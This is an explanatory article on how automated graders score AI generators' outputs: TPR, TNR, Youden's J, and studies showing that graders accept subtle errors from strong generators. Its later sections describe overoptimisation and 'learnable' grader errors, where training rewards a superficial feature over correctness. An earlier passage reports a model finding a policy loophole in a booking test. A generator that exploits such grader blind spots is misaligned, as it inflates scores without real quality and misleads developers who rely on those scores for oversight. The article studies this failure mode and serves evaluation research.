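# Keeping an AI generator's outputs within what its automated grader can judge

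## What generators and automated graders do, and how one can outrun the other

An automated grader is a program or AI model that scores the output of another AI model, called the generator. That output may be an answer to a question, a new exam problem or an imitation of how some person would behave. AI developers use automated graders to train and measure models, mostly because training requires far more verdicts than they could afford to get from people. The scores are meaningful only while the grader can judge the generator's outputs. A generator that improves, or merely changes, can start producing outputs the grader can't judge, and developers can't tell from the scores alone that this has happened.

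In the simplest setup, one model writes answers and a second model scores them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mathematical experts first scored a sample of machine-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The team trained a grader to predict those scores, then trained a generator to write proofs that the grader would score highly. The grader uses a rubric and has no reference proof to compare with.

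The generator can also write the questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one language model. One copy, the challenger, writes mathematics problems. The other, the solver, attempts each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. The challenger's reward is highest for problems on which about half of the solver's attempts agree with that key. No human writes a question or checks an answer, so a single base model supplies the problems, the attempts and the answer key.

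A model that plays a student should answer as that student would, mistakes included. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models play middle-school pupils in online maths tutoring and scored each reply mainly by its likeness to what the real pupil wrote at that point. Their automated measures include whether both replies are right or both wrong, whether they contain the same error, and how close the wording is. A correct answer loses marks if the real pupil got it wrong. A capable model therefore has to imitate someone with less knowledge, a difficulty that Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. A simulated student can also be the grader. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a chess tutor using a simulated player's response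 to its advice as the reward.

### From a score to a changed model

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to turn scores into a different generator. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, set out the version behind most open reasoning models. It runs as a loop:

1. The generator takes one task and writes several attempts at it.
2. The grader scores each attempt, typically 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected.
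3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. The program adjusts the generator's internal weights so that attempts above the average become more probable and attempts below it less probable. Then it moves to the next task.

Suppose the grader accepts two attempts out of four. The average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted attempt gets a value of +1 and each rejected attempt gets −1. If one of the accepted attempts is wrong, it still gets +1, the same as the correct one. The loop has no other source of information about correctness, so, as Gupta and Joshi note, it amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes. If the grader accepts all four attempts, or none, every value is zero and the generator learns nothing from that task. Researchers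 call the generator at any point in this process the policy, which is a probability distribution over the outputs it might write.

Scores are also used outside this loop. Scarlatos and colleagues wrote several candidate replies for each turn of a dialogue, scored them all once, and trained the student model to prefer the better of each pair. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, draw 64 answers to a problem and keep only those that a grader accepts, without changing any weights. Evaluations report the scores themselves as the result.

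### Kinds of grader

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from an output and compares it with a trusted reference answer supplied beforehand. It may compare the two character by character or check whether they are mathematically equal, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses character matching for a set of general-knowledge questions and mathematical matching for arithmetic and competition problems. Matchers are fast and cheap to run, but *VerifyBench* (2025) describes them as brittle because they ignore the reasoning behind an answer and can miss a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. In an example from OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a feature the company is now retiring, a strict string check gives no credit for "1" when the reference is "1.0".

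A grader can test a generator's code by running it on prepared inputs and checking the outputs. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses as an example, a repair counts only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The result covers only the behaviour that the tests exercise.

Many outputs, such as letters of condolence, have no reference answer or test. For these, developers can train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgements (commonly, which of two replies a person preferred) and then gives any new reply a numerical score, usually without reasons.

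A language-model judge is a general-purpose model instructed to grade. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, the judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It receives the question, the reference answer and the generator's answer, and replies yes or no. The researchers withheld the generator's reasoning so that it could not bias the verdict. Other judges use a rubric. Some see only the question and the generator's answer, which makes grading much harder. Anthropic says model-based graders are flexible enough to handle open-ended work, but warns that their verdicts vary between runs, cost more than code-based grading and need calibration against human graders. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with rule-based and with model-based graders and found that a strong model grader became highly important on data that was harder to verify.

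These kinds of grader overlap. DeepSeek's proof grader writes out its objections, as a judge does, but it learned to grade from experts' scores, as a reward model does.

### The competence range and three ways out of it

A grader's competence range is the set of tasks and outputs on which its verdicts are accurate enough for their use. A grader that errs on one answer in twenty may be accurate enough for a rough comparison of two models but not for training one, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward.

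Two rates describe a grader's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. An incorrect output that the grader accepts is an accepted error, which many papers call a false positive. Neither rate is enough alone, because a grader that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0. Both rates are averages over a particular collection of outputs, so they can change when the tasks or the generator change, even if the grader stays the same.

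A generator's outputs can exceed what its grader can judge when the task is too hard for the grader. Zhou and colleagues found that judges without an answer key tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they are grading. On hard problems, the judge's own solution is more often wrong, so the judge rejects more correct answers and its true positive rate (TPR) falls.

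Errors can also be too subtle for a grader to catch. Weak generators often contradict themselves within a solution, which makes their errors easy to spot. The strong generators that Zhou and colleagues studied were more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. The resulting solutions are wrong but well structured, and judges accept many of them, which lowers the judges' true negative rate (TNR).

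The output may also be of a kind on which nobody tested the grader, and then the grader can accept a bad output or reject a good one. Gupta and Joshi report language-model judges that approve a response that is just a single colon, and rule-based matchers that do well on mathematics but reject about half of the correct answers in general science. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the one the test expected.

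### Why checking is often easier than producing

Developers accept these risks because checking an output tends to be easier than producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, but checking a finished grid is trivial. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, while any visitor can quickly see whether it works, though not whether it leaks passwords. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects the idea to the distinction in psychology between recall and recognition, and to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

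*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes the argument more precise. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. Someone who can only check would have to find the answer by testing candidates one at a time, which is slow. So with a single correct answer, checking is essentially never harder than producing. This no longer holds when there are many correct answers, because the producer needs only one of them, perhaps an easy one, while the checker must judge any answer it is given, including borderline ones.

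Wei also gives examples of tasks where checking takes as much work as generating, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a diet of bison and broccoli takes years, though anyone can propose it in a moment. People can make checking easier by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does much the same for code.

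Measurements on language models are mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check each step of their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. That is encouraging, but the comparison is easy to pass. A model that approved every step would match its share of correct steps, and one that rejected every step would beat that share wherever fewer than half the steps were right.

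Shao and colleagues report that models were not better at checking than at generating when proofs were written in ordinary mathematical language. Models whose training rewarded only final answers often passed invalid proofs, even ones with obvious logical flaws. When a model had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate grader easily found faults. DeepSeek had to train the checking ability before it could use it. For plain facts, *The Future of Facts* finds a robust advantage for checking, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. It also cites other work in which models were better at generating than at checking.

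Even where grading is easier than generating, that comparison assumes a grader and a generator of equal ability. Graders are often smaller and cheaper than the generators they score. During training, the generator also keeps changing, while the grader stays the same unless someone retrains it.

### A worked example

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and its grader has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7. The grader accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Now suppose a stronger generator gets 80 right, but its mistakes are subtler, so the same grader's TNR falls to 0.2. Zhou and colleagues measured a drop of about this size for one grader in mathematics.

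| | First generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| TPR and TNR of the grader | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.2 |
| Correct answers accepted | 54 | 72 |
| Accepted errors | 12 | 16 |
| Share wrong before grading | 40% | 20% |
| Share wrong among accepted answers | 18% (12 of 66) | 18% (16 of 88) |

Grading cuts the share of wrong answers by more than half with the first generator, but only from 20% to 18% with the stronger one. The grader also rejects 8 correct answers and only 4 wrong ones from the stronger generator, compared with 6 correct and 28 wrong from the first.

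The two 18% figures match because the stronger generator's gain in accuracy exactly cancels the grader's loss in TNR. The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds before grading multiplied by TPR / (1 − TNR). For the first generator, that is 60/40 × 0.9/0.3, or 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. For the stronger one, it is 80/20 × 0.9/0.8, or 4 × 1.125 = 4.5. If TNR fell further, to 0.1, the multiplier would be 1 and an acceptance would carry no information about whether the answer is right.

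In this example the number of accepted answers rises from 66 to 88, and the generator really has improved. But the score can also rise without any improvement. Suppose a generator still gets only 60 answers right, but its errors become as subtle as those of the stronger one. The grader then accepts 54 correct answers and 32 wrong ones, 86 in all. The score has risen by 20 points although the generator gives no more correct answers than before, and 37% of the answers the grader accepts are wrong. Researchers call this overoptimisation: training or selection against a grader raises the score while true quality stalls or falls. OpenAI advises developers to check for it by comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts.

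## What decides whether a grader can judge an output

Zhou and colleagues tested a similar case. They had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, mark solutions to mathematics problems without an answer key. On the same set of problems, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

They belong to a large experiment on what makes grading succeed. Zhou and colleagues used 15 models, 14 open ones and OpenAI's GPT-4o, each as both generator and grader. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics (from school word problems to competition questions), 1,196 on college-level knowledge, and 901 that test reasoning in ordinary language. Every model attempted every problem 64 times. The graders then received eight of those attempts per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible.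 For each attempt, they wrote out some reasoning and gave a verdict without seeing a reference answer. The researchers used the reference answers to calculate each grader's TPR and TNR.

The measurement was possible because all of these problems have a single checkable answer. For essays, legal strategies and research plans, which don't have one, the evidence comes from smaller studies that use human experts as the standard.

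### Hard tasks lead graders to reject correct answers

Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by the share of attempts that reached the right answer, averaged over all 15 generators. In all three subject areas, graders accepted a larger share of correct solutions as problems got easier. Difficulty had no consistent effect on the share of incorrect solutions they rejected (TNR). The main effect of harder problems is therefore that graders wrongly reject a larger share of correct solutions.

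To see how often graders made wrong judgments because they compared a solution with their own, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's written reasoning. When GPT-4o rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its reasoning contained a mistake in its own working 39% of the time. The other 61% of these rejections need another explanation, unless GPT-4.1-mini missed mistakes in the reasoning.

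In one of these cases, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each ball a different colour. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob is choosing from six balls, two of which share a colour, and the bags match if he picks either of those, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models in the study, got it right. GPT-4o also counted two favourable outcomes out of six, but then said that the correct probability was 1/5 and marked the solution wrong.

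A grader that judges answers by comparing them with its own can do worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has three options and the grader always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0. It accepts about half of the wrong answers because they match its own, so its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.5. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Graders did fall below 0.5 on hard reasoning problems, some of which had three options. They didn't in mathematics, where two wrong answers seldom match.

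Measuring difficulty this way takes an answer key, and a developer who relies on a grader often has none. A substitute is to draw several answers from one model and see how much they disagree. Zhou and colleagues drew eight from Qwen2.5-3B and calculated

difficulty = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 8,

where pⱼ is the share of the eight attempts that gave answer j. Eight identical answers score 0, eight different ones score 1, and an even split between two answers scores 1/3. The effect of difficulty on TPR looked the same with this measure. It can still mislead on a single problem, since a model that makes the same mistake eight times gets a score of 0.

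### Strong generators make errors that graders accept

A generator's strength had little effect on TPR, which was mostly above 0.7 and rose towards 1 for the strongest generators. The effect on TNR was large and appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every grader. To control for problem difficulty, the researchers compared generators only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution per problem from each.

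Graders may reject a smaller share of wrong solutions from stronger generators (a lower true negative rate, or TNR) because those generators make fewer crude mistakes. To test this explanation, GPT-4.1-mini was used to check wrong solutions for three kinds of surface error: contradicting an earlier statement, getting basic arithmetic or an elementary fact wrong, and failing to give a final answer. These errors became less common as generators got stronger. That fits the fall in TNR, because a grader can detect any of the three without knowing how to solve the problem.

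One pair of solutions shows the difference. In the problem, Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2, the only even prime, or if both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and noted that 2 and an odd prime make an odd sum, but it then added that case to the others and concluded that the sum is always even. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, caught the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself.

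GPT-4o made a single mistake on the same problem. It left out the case where both players pick 2, and the rest of its solution followed correctly from there, giving 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated its faulty reasoning. The grader had solved the problem when marking the other solution, but here it followed the coherent argument it was given instead of working out the answer itself.

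Errors in the benchmarks' answer keys may account for some of the measured fall. If a key is wrong, a generator's correct answer counts as an error, and rightly accepting it lowers the grader's true negative rate (TNR). Strong generators make fewer real errors, so these cases would make up a larger share of their recorded errors. But this seems unlikely to cause a fall from 0.68 to 0.17 by itself, and the examples and the count of surface errors support the researchers' explanation.

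The pattern also held with different prompts and graders. TNR still fell as generators got stronger when the grader was prompted to solve the problem before looking for faults, and when it was instead prompted to check step by step. It also fell with Qwen3-235B, a much larger grader, and fell less steeply with two "thinking" models that write long chains of reasoning before giving a verdict. Unlike the other graders, these two models caught more errors on easier problems.

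This limits how much a grader can improve a strong generator's outputs. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers to 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty. Google's Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and by 2.5 points afterwards. The gap narrowed because GPT-4o was better at removing the smaller model's mistakes. Filtering helped the strongest generators much less.

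### How far the grader's own ability helps

Using a better model as the grader can help, but Zhou and colleagues found that the benefit varied with problem difficulty. Across all problems, grading accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of problems the grader solved.

The correlation between solving and grading was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, where it was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, grading accuracy levelled off. In one band of difficulty, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both graded with a balanced accuracy of around 0.7. The researchers suggest that reliable grading requires a high enough level of solving ability, and that even their best models fell short of it on the hard problems.

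Nearly every capable model solves the easiest problems, so solving ability doesn't explain differences in how well models grade them. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all of these problems, but their balanced accuracy as graders differed by about 0.1. The graders differ in whether they notice a subtle mistake in a solution they didn't write. A test of solving doesn't measure this, so a developer choosing between two strong graders would have to test them on grading.

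The benefit of using a larger grader varies in the same way. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong generators. It shrank in these cases because neither grader improved the results much.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examines, question by question, how a model's ability to solve a question relates to its ability to grade answers to it. Six models each answered 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Forty of the questions were mathematics and reasoning problems from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and 160 were new ones on business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees, given an expert's solution to each question, marked every answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.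 Five of the six models then graded the answers under three conditions: with no reference, with the grading model's own answer as the reference, and with a reference that a human had written or corrected.

When the judges marked one answer at a time, four of them agreed with the analysts to the extent shown in the table. The figures are kappa scores, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

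| Judge | No reference, questions the judge got right | No reference, questions the judge got wrong | Human reference, questions the judge got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Three of the four judges agreed with the analysts far less on questions the judges themselves had got wrong. Yi 1.5 34B agreed poorly on both sets. The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because the questions a judge gets wrong are harder in general and kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in each set. The last two columns avoid both problems because they cover the same questions and answers. With a human reference, every judge's agreement roughly doubled or better. The judges had evidently struggled because they lacked the solution, not because the answers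 were too obscure to grade.

A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. Yi 1.5 34B got 36% of the finance questions right, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. Yet with human references, Yi reached a kappa of 0.63 over all the questions, while GPT-4o reached 0.48 without a reference and 0.52 with its own answer as the reference. Krumdick and colleagues report a similar reversal for the even smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

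They also conclude that giving a judge its own answer as a reference helps only if the judge can already answer the question. The evidence comes mainly from a test in which judges picked the correct answer from a pair. The results were less clear when judges marked single answers. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse with its own answer on questions it had got right and slightly better on those it had got wrong, though the margins of error are wide. Reference answers help only if they are correct, and the researchers had to fix 15 of the 40 in the MT-Bench sample.

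If a judge can answer most of the questions in a test, its average agreement with people will look good. That average can hide its failures on the minority of questions where a developer most needs a reliable verdict.

### Expert work

Mathematics and finance questions with one right answer are relatively easy to grade. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on schemes for minimising US tax, where even establishing the correct verdict is expensive. A tax specialist took at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each of the 36 known strategies in the dataset, and many such specialists charge over $1,000 an hour.

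In one task, a model had to fill in a missing step of a strategy. The grader, OpenAI's o1, scored the result from 0 to 3 by how closely it matched the original step. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with an expert's. This statistic compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

In another task, models wrote whole strategies from scratch. A strategy entirely different from the known one could still earn full marks if it worked legally and made commercial sense. Three newer models then graded a sample of these strategies using the same rubric as the expert. Their grades correlated with the expert's at 0.48 for OpenAI's o3, 0.48 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.30 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

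Blair-Stanek and colleagues attribute the difference to a whole strategy being harder to grade than a single step. That is probably part of the reason, but the graders also had different information. For the missing step, the grader compared the output with a known answer. For the whole strategy, it had only the strategy and the rubric, and had to decide whether an unfamiliar scheme would work under tax law. The graders were also different models. So the study shows that grading a missing step against a known answer is reliable and grading a whole strategy without one isn't, but it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of having a known answer.

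Most of the errors were overly generous grades. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave a strategy the lowest grade, and it graded half of them higher than the expert did. The researchers also sabotaged each of the 36 known strategies by replacing one step so that the strategy could no longer work. They then had each model judge whether the sabotaged strategies were at least viable, meaning that they had a reasonable basis in law. No expert would have rated any of them viable, but Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 20, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 14, o3 for 12 and the older Llama 3.3 70B for 31.

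*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives a similar warning from another legal setting. Language models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and a committee of the chamber's members and judges assessed their performance. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the committee expected more than 90%. When another language model graded the exam, its results differed substantially from the human graders'.

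The largest test of this kind, *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), used proofs by five models for 272 mathematics problems at late-undergraduate and early-graduate level. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Seven models then marked the same proofs without a reference proof, using a detailed rubric for each problem that the experts had revised to match their own standards.

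The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.62. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of them and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The judges wrongly rejected proofs much less often. DeepSeek-V3, the harshest judge, rejected 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed, so every judge had a true positive rate (TPR) of at least 0.87.

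DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', so it would have been chosen on pass rate alone. Yet about 21 of every 100 verdicts it gives are wrong. It passes about 13 proofs that the experts failed and fails about 8 that they passed, and because these errors partly cancel, its total number of passes is off by less than 5. If its verdicts were used as a reward in training, those errors would reward the generator for bad proofs and penalize it for good ones.

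The judges' errors also varied by field, which a single figure for a judge's accuracy in mathematics would not show. The judges were most generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct some new object. Llama 4 Maverick's marks there were on average 0.36 above the experts'. Combinatorics was also among the weakest fields for the models that wrote the proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 27.3% of those problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 9.1%. In complex analysis, where proofs tend to follow standard recipes, some judges were harsher than the experts, apparently because they penalised proofs for omitting routine steps that a specialist would leave out.

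All seven judges missed a circular argument in one proof about certain symmetries of a number system that contains the rational numbers. The proof needed to show that these symmetries leave every rational number unchanged, but it assumed this instead. The expert gave the proof 0.5, while judges including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro gave it full marks.

More detailed instructions didn't seem to help either. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its marks and the experts' was 0.67 with this rubric and 0.69 with the first. The researchers conclude that the model largely relies on its own standard for a good proof rather than on the rubric.

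These graders are old by the standards of late 2026. Most of the models tested by Zhou and colleagues and by Krumdick and colleagues came out in 2024, the graders in the tax study date from the first half of 2025, and newer versions have followed even the latest judges of the university proofs. Current models would very likely grade the same outputs better. But they also write better outputs, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the remaining errors will be harder to find. The specific rates are a poor guide to today's graders, but their dependence on difficulty and on the generator's strength is more likely to hold.

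Newer models have been tested on a task with no answer key, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, compared models' choices with experts' labels on 92 pairs of proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

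These scores are imprecise because there are so few pairs. A model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score somewhat under 50% needn't mean a model has got worse. Experts also disagree fairly often about which proposal is better, as the human score of 77% shows. Still, the newer models didn't beat 60%, as they should have if skill at judging research rose in step with general ability.

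### Whether a grader must be able to solve the task

Graders can judge some outputs they couldn't have produced, and they can misjudge others that they could have. The results of Krumdick and colleagues might suggest that a model shouldn't grade questions it can't answer. That is a sensible default for a judge that works alone, but it doesn't hold as a general principle.

A model that is good at solving problems can still misgrade solutions. On the prime-number problem, Qwen2.5-72B could find the right answer but still approved a wrong one. In the proof study, Gemini 3.0 Pro was the best of the five models at writing proofs, with 86.4% of its attempts passing, but it was one of the judges that missed the circular argument. Grading is a different task from solving because the grader has to check a path someone else chose, including steps that look too ordinary to question, while a solver only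 has to find one path that works.

A grader doesn't need to know the right answer to reject a solution that contradicts itself, which is why weak generators are easy to grade. A grader with a reference can also judge answers to problems it can't reliably solve. In the tax study, even the best models filled in a missing step perfectly only slightly more than half the time, yet o1 graded such steps almost as the expert did.

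Plain facts are the best-documented case of a model judging what it can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. After each pass through the training material, they tested whether each model could state the fact, confirm a correct statement of it, and reject a false one. All the models learned to tell true from false before they could state the facts themselves. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to state the original facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

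Something similar holds for real facts in a much larger model. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When given a score to judge, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model will accept the true score and reject the false one in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), which is better than it does when asked for the score directly.

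How far this carries over to grading depends on how plausible the false answers are. *The Future of Facts* notes that it's much easier to reject "banana" as the capital of France than "London". A generator in training will produce plausible errors like "London". The study found signs that leading models also have more trouble rejecting plausible errors. When asked about weekly music charts, they were worse at rejecting a wrong song if that song had held the same position a week earlier or later.

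Graders can also make mistakes when facts change. When the researchers retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer, but as graders they still accepted the old one too. The new training material included nothing to show that the old answer was now false. A grader that relies on its memory could therefore approve outdated answers from a generator, even if it would never give those answers itself.

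Smaller models also had a larger gap between checking facts and producing them, but they kept more of the ability to accept true statements than of the ability to reject false ones. A developer who picks a small model as a judge to save money may therefore get a high TPR and a low TNR, meaning that the judge approves most correct answers but also many wrong ones.

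## What training does when the grader makes mistakes

A grader that approves most correct answers but also many wrong ones does limited harm if a developer only uses it to compare finished models, because it inflates their scores without changing their outputs. During training, approving a wrong answer usually makes similar errors more likely, so the next batch contains more of them. An error rate measured on the generator's first outputs can therefore badly understate the problem.

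Gupta and Joshi report one case in which researchers tracked this drift. A weak judge scored a model's answers to medical questions against a list of criteria. As training went on, the judge credited the model with meeting criteria it had not met before, and the share of these new credits that were mistaken grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Measurements like this are rare, and almost all the error rates in the survey come from fixed collections of outputs.

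### The signal factor J

Suppose for now that the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an output is correct. A correct output then scores 1 with probability TPR, and an incorrect one scores 1 with probability 1 − TNR. If c is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, the expected score is

E[score | c] = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) × c.

The first term is the same for every output, so it disappears when the training program subtracts the group's average. Correctness affects the score only through the factor in front of c:

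J = TPR + TNR − 1.

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the expected score of a correct output minus that of an incorrect one. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that accepts everything or flips a coin. It is negative if the grader accepts a larger share of incorrect outputs than of correct ones.

In the earlier worked example, a stronger generator made subtler mistakes, which lowered the grader's TNR from 0.7 to 0.2 and J from 0.6 to 0.1.

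| | First generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 60% | 80% |
| TPR and TNR of the grader | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.2 |
| Expected score of a correct answer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected score of a wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| J | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| J divided by the standard deviation | 1.27 | 0.31 |

The training program also divides by the standard deviation (last row), which offsets some of the loss. The signal therefore shrinks by a factor of about four instead of six.

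Suppose the grader scores one correct and one wrong answer to the same question. J is the chance that it accepts only the correct one minus the chance that it accepts only the wrong one. With the first generator, these chances are 63% (0.9 × 0.7) and 3% (0.1 × 0.3). With the stronger generator, whose J is 0.1, they are 18% and 8%, and the rest of the time the two answers get the same score. For every nine comparisons that push the stronger generator in the right direction, four push it in the wrong one.

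Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J predicts for a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the generator gives either a right or a wrong solution to a task, and the probability p of a wrong one changes over training time t as

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, wrong solutions die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is below zero, wrong solutions take over.

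The model also predicts that, as long as J is positive, training with a poor grader reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect one, but takes longer. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Late in training, p is close to √(TPR(1 − TPR)) / (ηJt). The two graders in the table have the same TPR, so reaching any given low error rate would take six times as many steps at a J of 0.1 as at 0.6. If the generator never solves a task, p stays at 1 however accurate the grader is, because there is no correct attempt to reinforce.

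To test the prediction, Gupta and Joshi trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python programming and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. Final accuracy was 20.8 with correct verdicts, but at a J of 0.3 it was 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. Two passes through the training data were evidently too few for the noisy runs to catch up, and wrong acceptances lowered accuracy more than J alone predicts.

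J can also be positive on average but negative on particular tasks. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so J was negative for the graders whose balanced accuracy fell below 0.5 on Zhou and colleagues' hard reasoning problems. The training loop compares attempts at the same task, so on those problems it would reward wrong attempts more often than right ones.

J can also change during a run. If TNR falls as the generator improves, J shrinks, and the model of Rad and colleagues implies that progress stops where TPR and TNR add up to 1. Beyond that point, training would make the generator worse until its mistakes were again easy enough to catch, so the generator would level off without having learned any trick. This is an inference from the equation. Gupta and Joshi report that some learned graders lose accuracy as reinforcement learning goes on, but they treat such a decline as a hypothesis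 for graders that check outputs against an answer key or tests.

### Random errors and learnable errors

The formula for J assumes that the probability of a grading mistake depends only on whether the output is correct. Gupta and Joshi, following Egashira and colleagues, call such mistakes random. They call a mistake systematic if its probability also depends on some property of the output, such as its format or a particular word. Most real mistakes are systematic. A systematic mistake in which the grader accepts wrong outputs is learnable if the policy can produce the property often enough for training to reinforce it.

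Suppose a generator writes 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct ones. Another 390 are wrong in ordinary ways, and the grader accepts 10% of those. The last 10 are wrong too, but share a superficial feature that makes the grader accept any output that has it. TNR is 351/400, or about 0.88, and J is about 0.78, so the grader looks very good. But outputs with the feature score 1.0 on average and correct outputs score only 0.9, so training rewards the feature more than correctness.

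If the feature spreads to every output, the grader accepts everything, so J is 0 and the generator stops improving. A developer who had checked the original 1,000 outputs by hand would have found 49 errors that the grader had accepted, only 10 of which had the feature.

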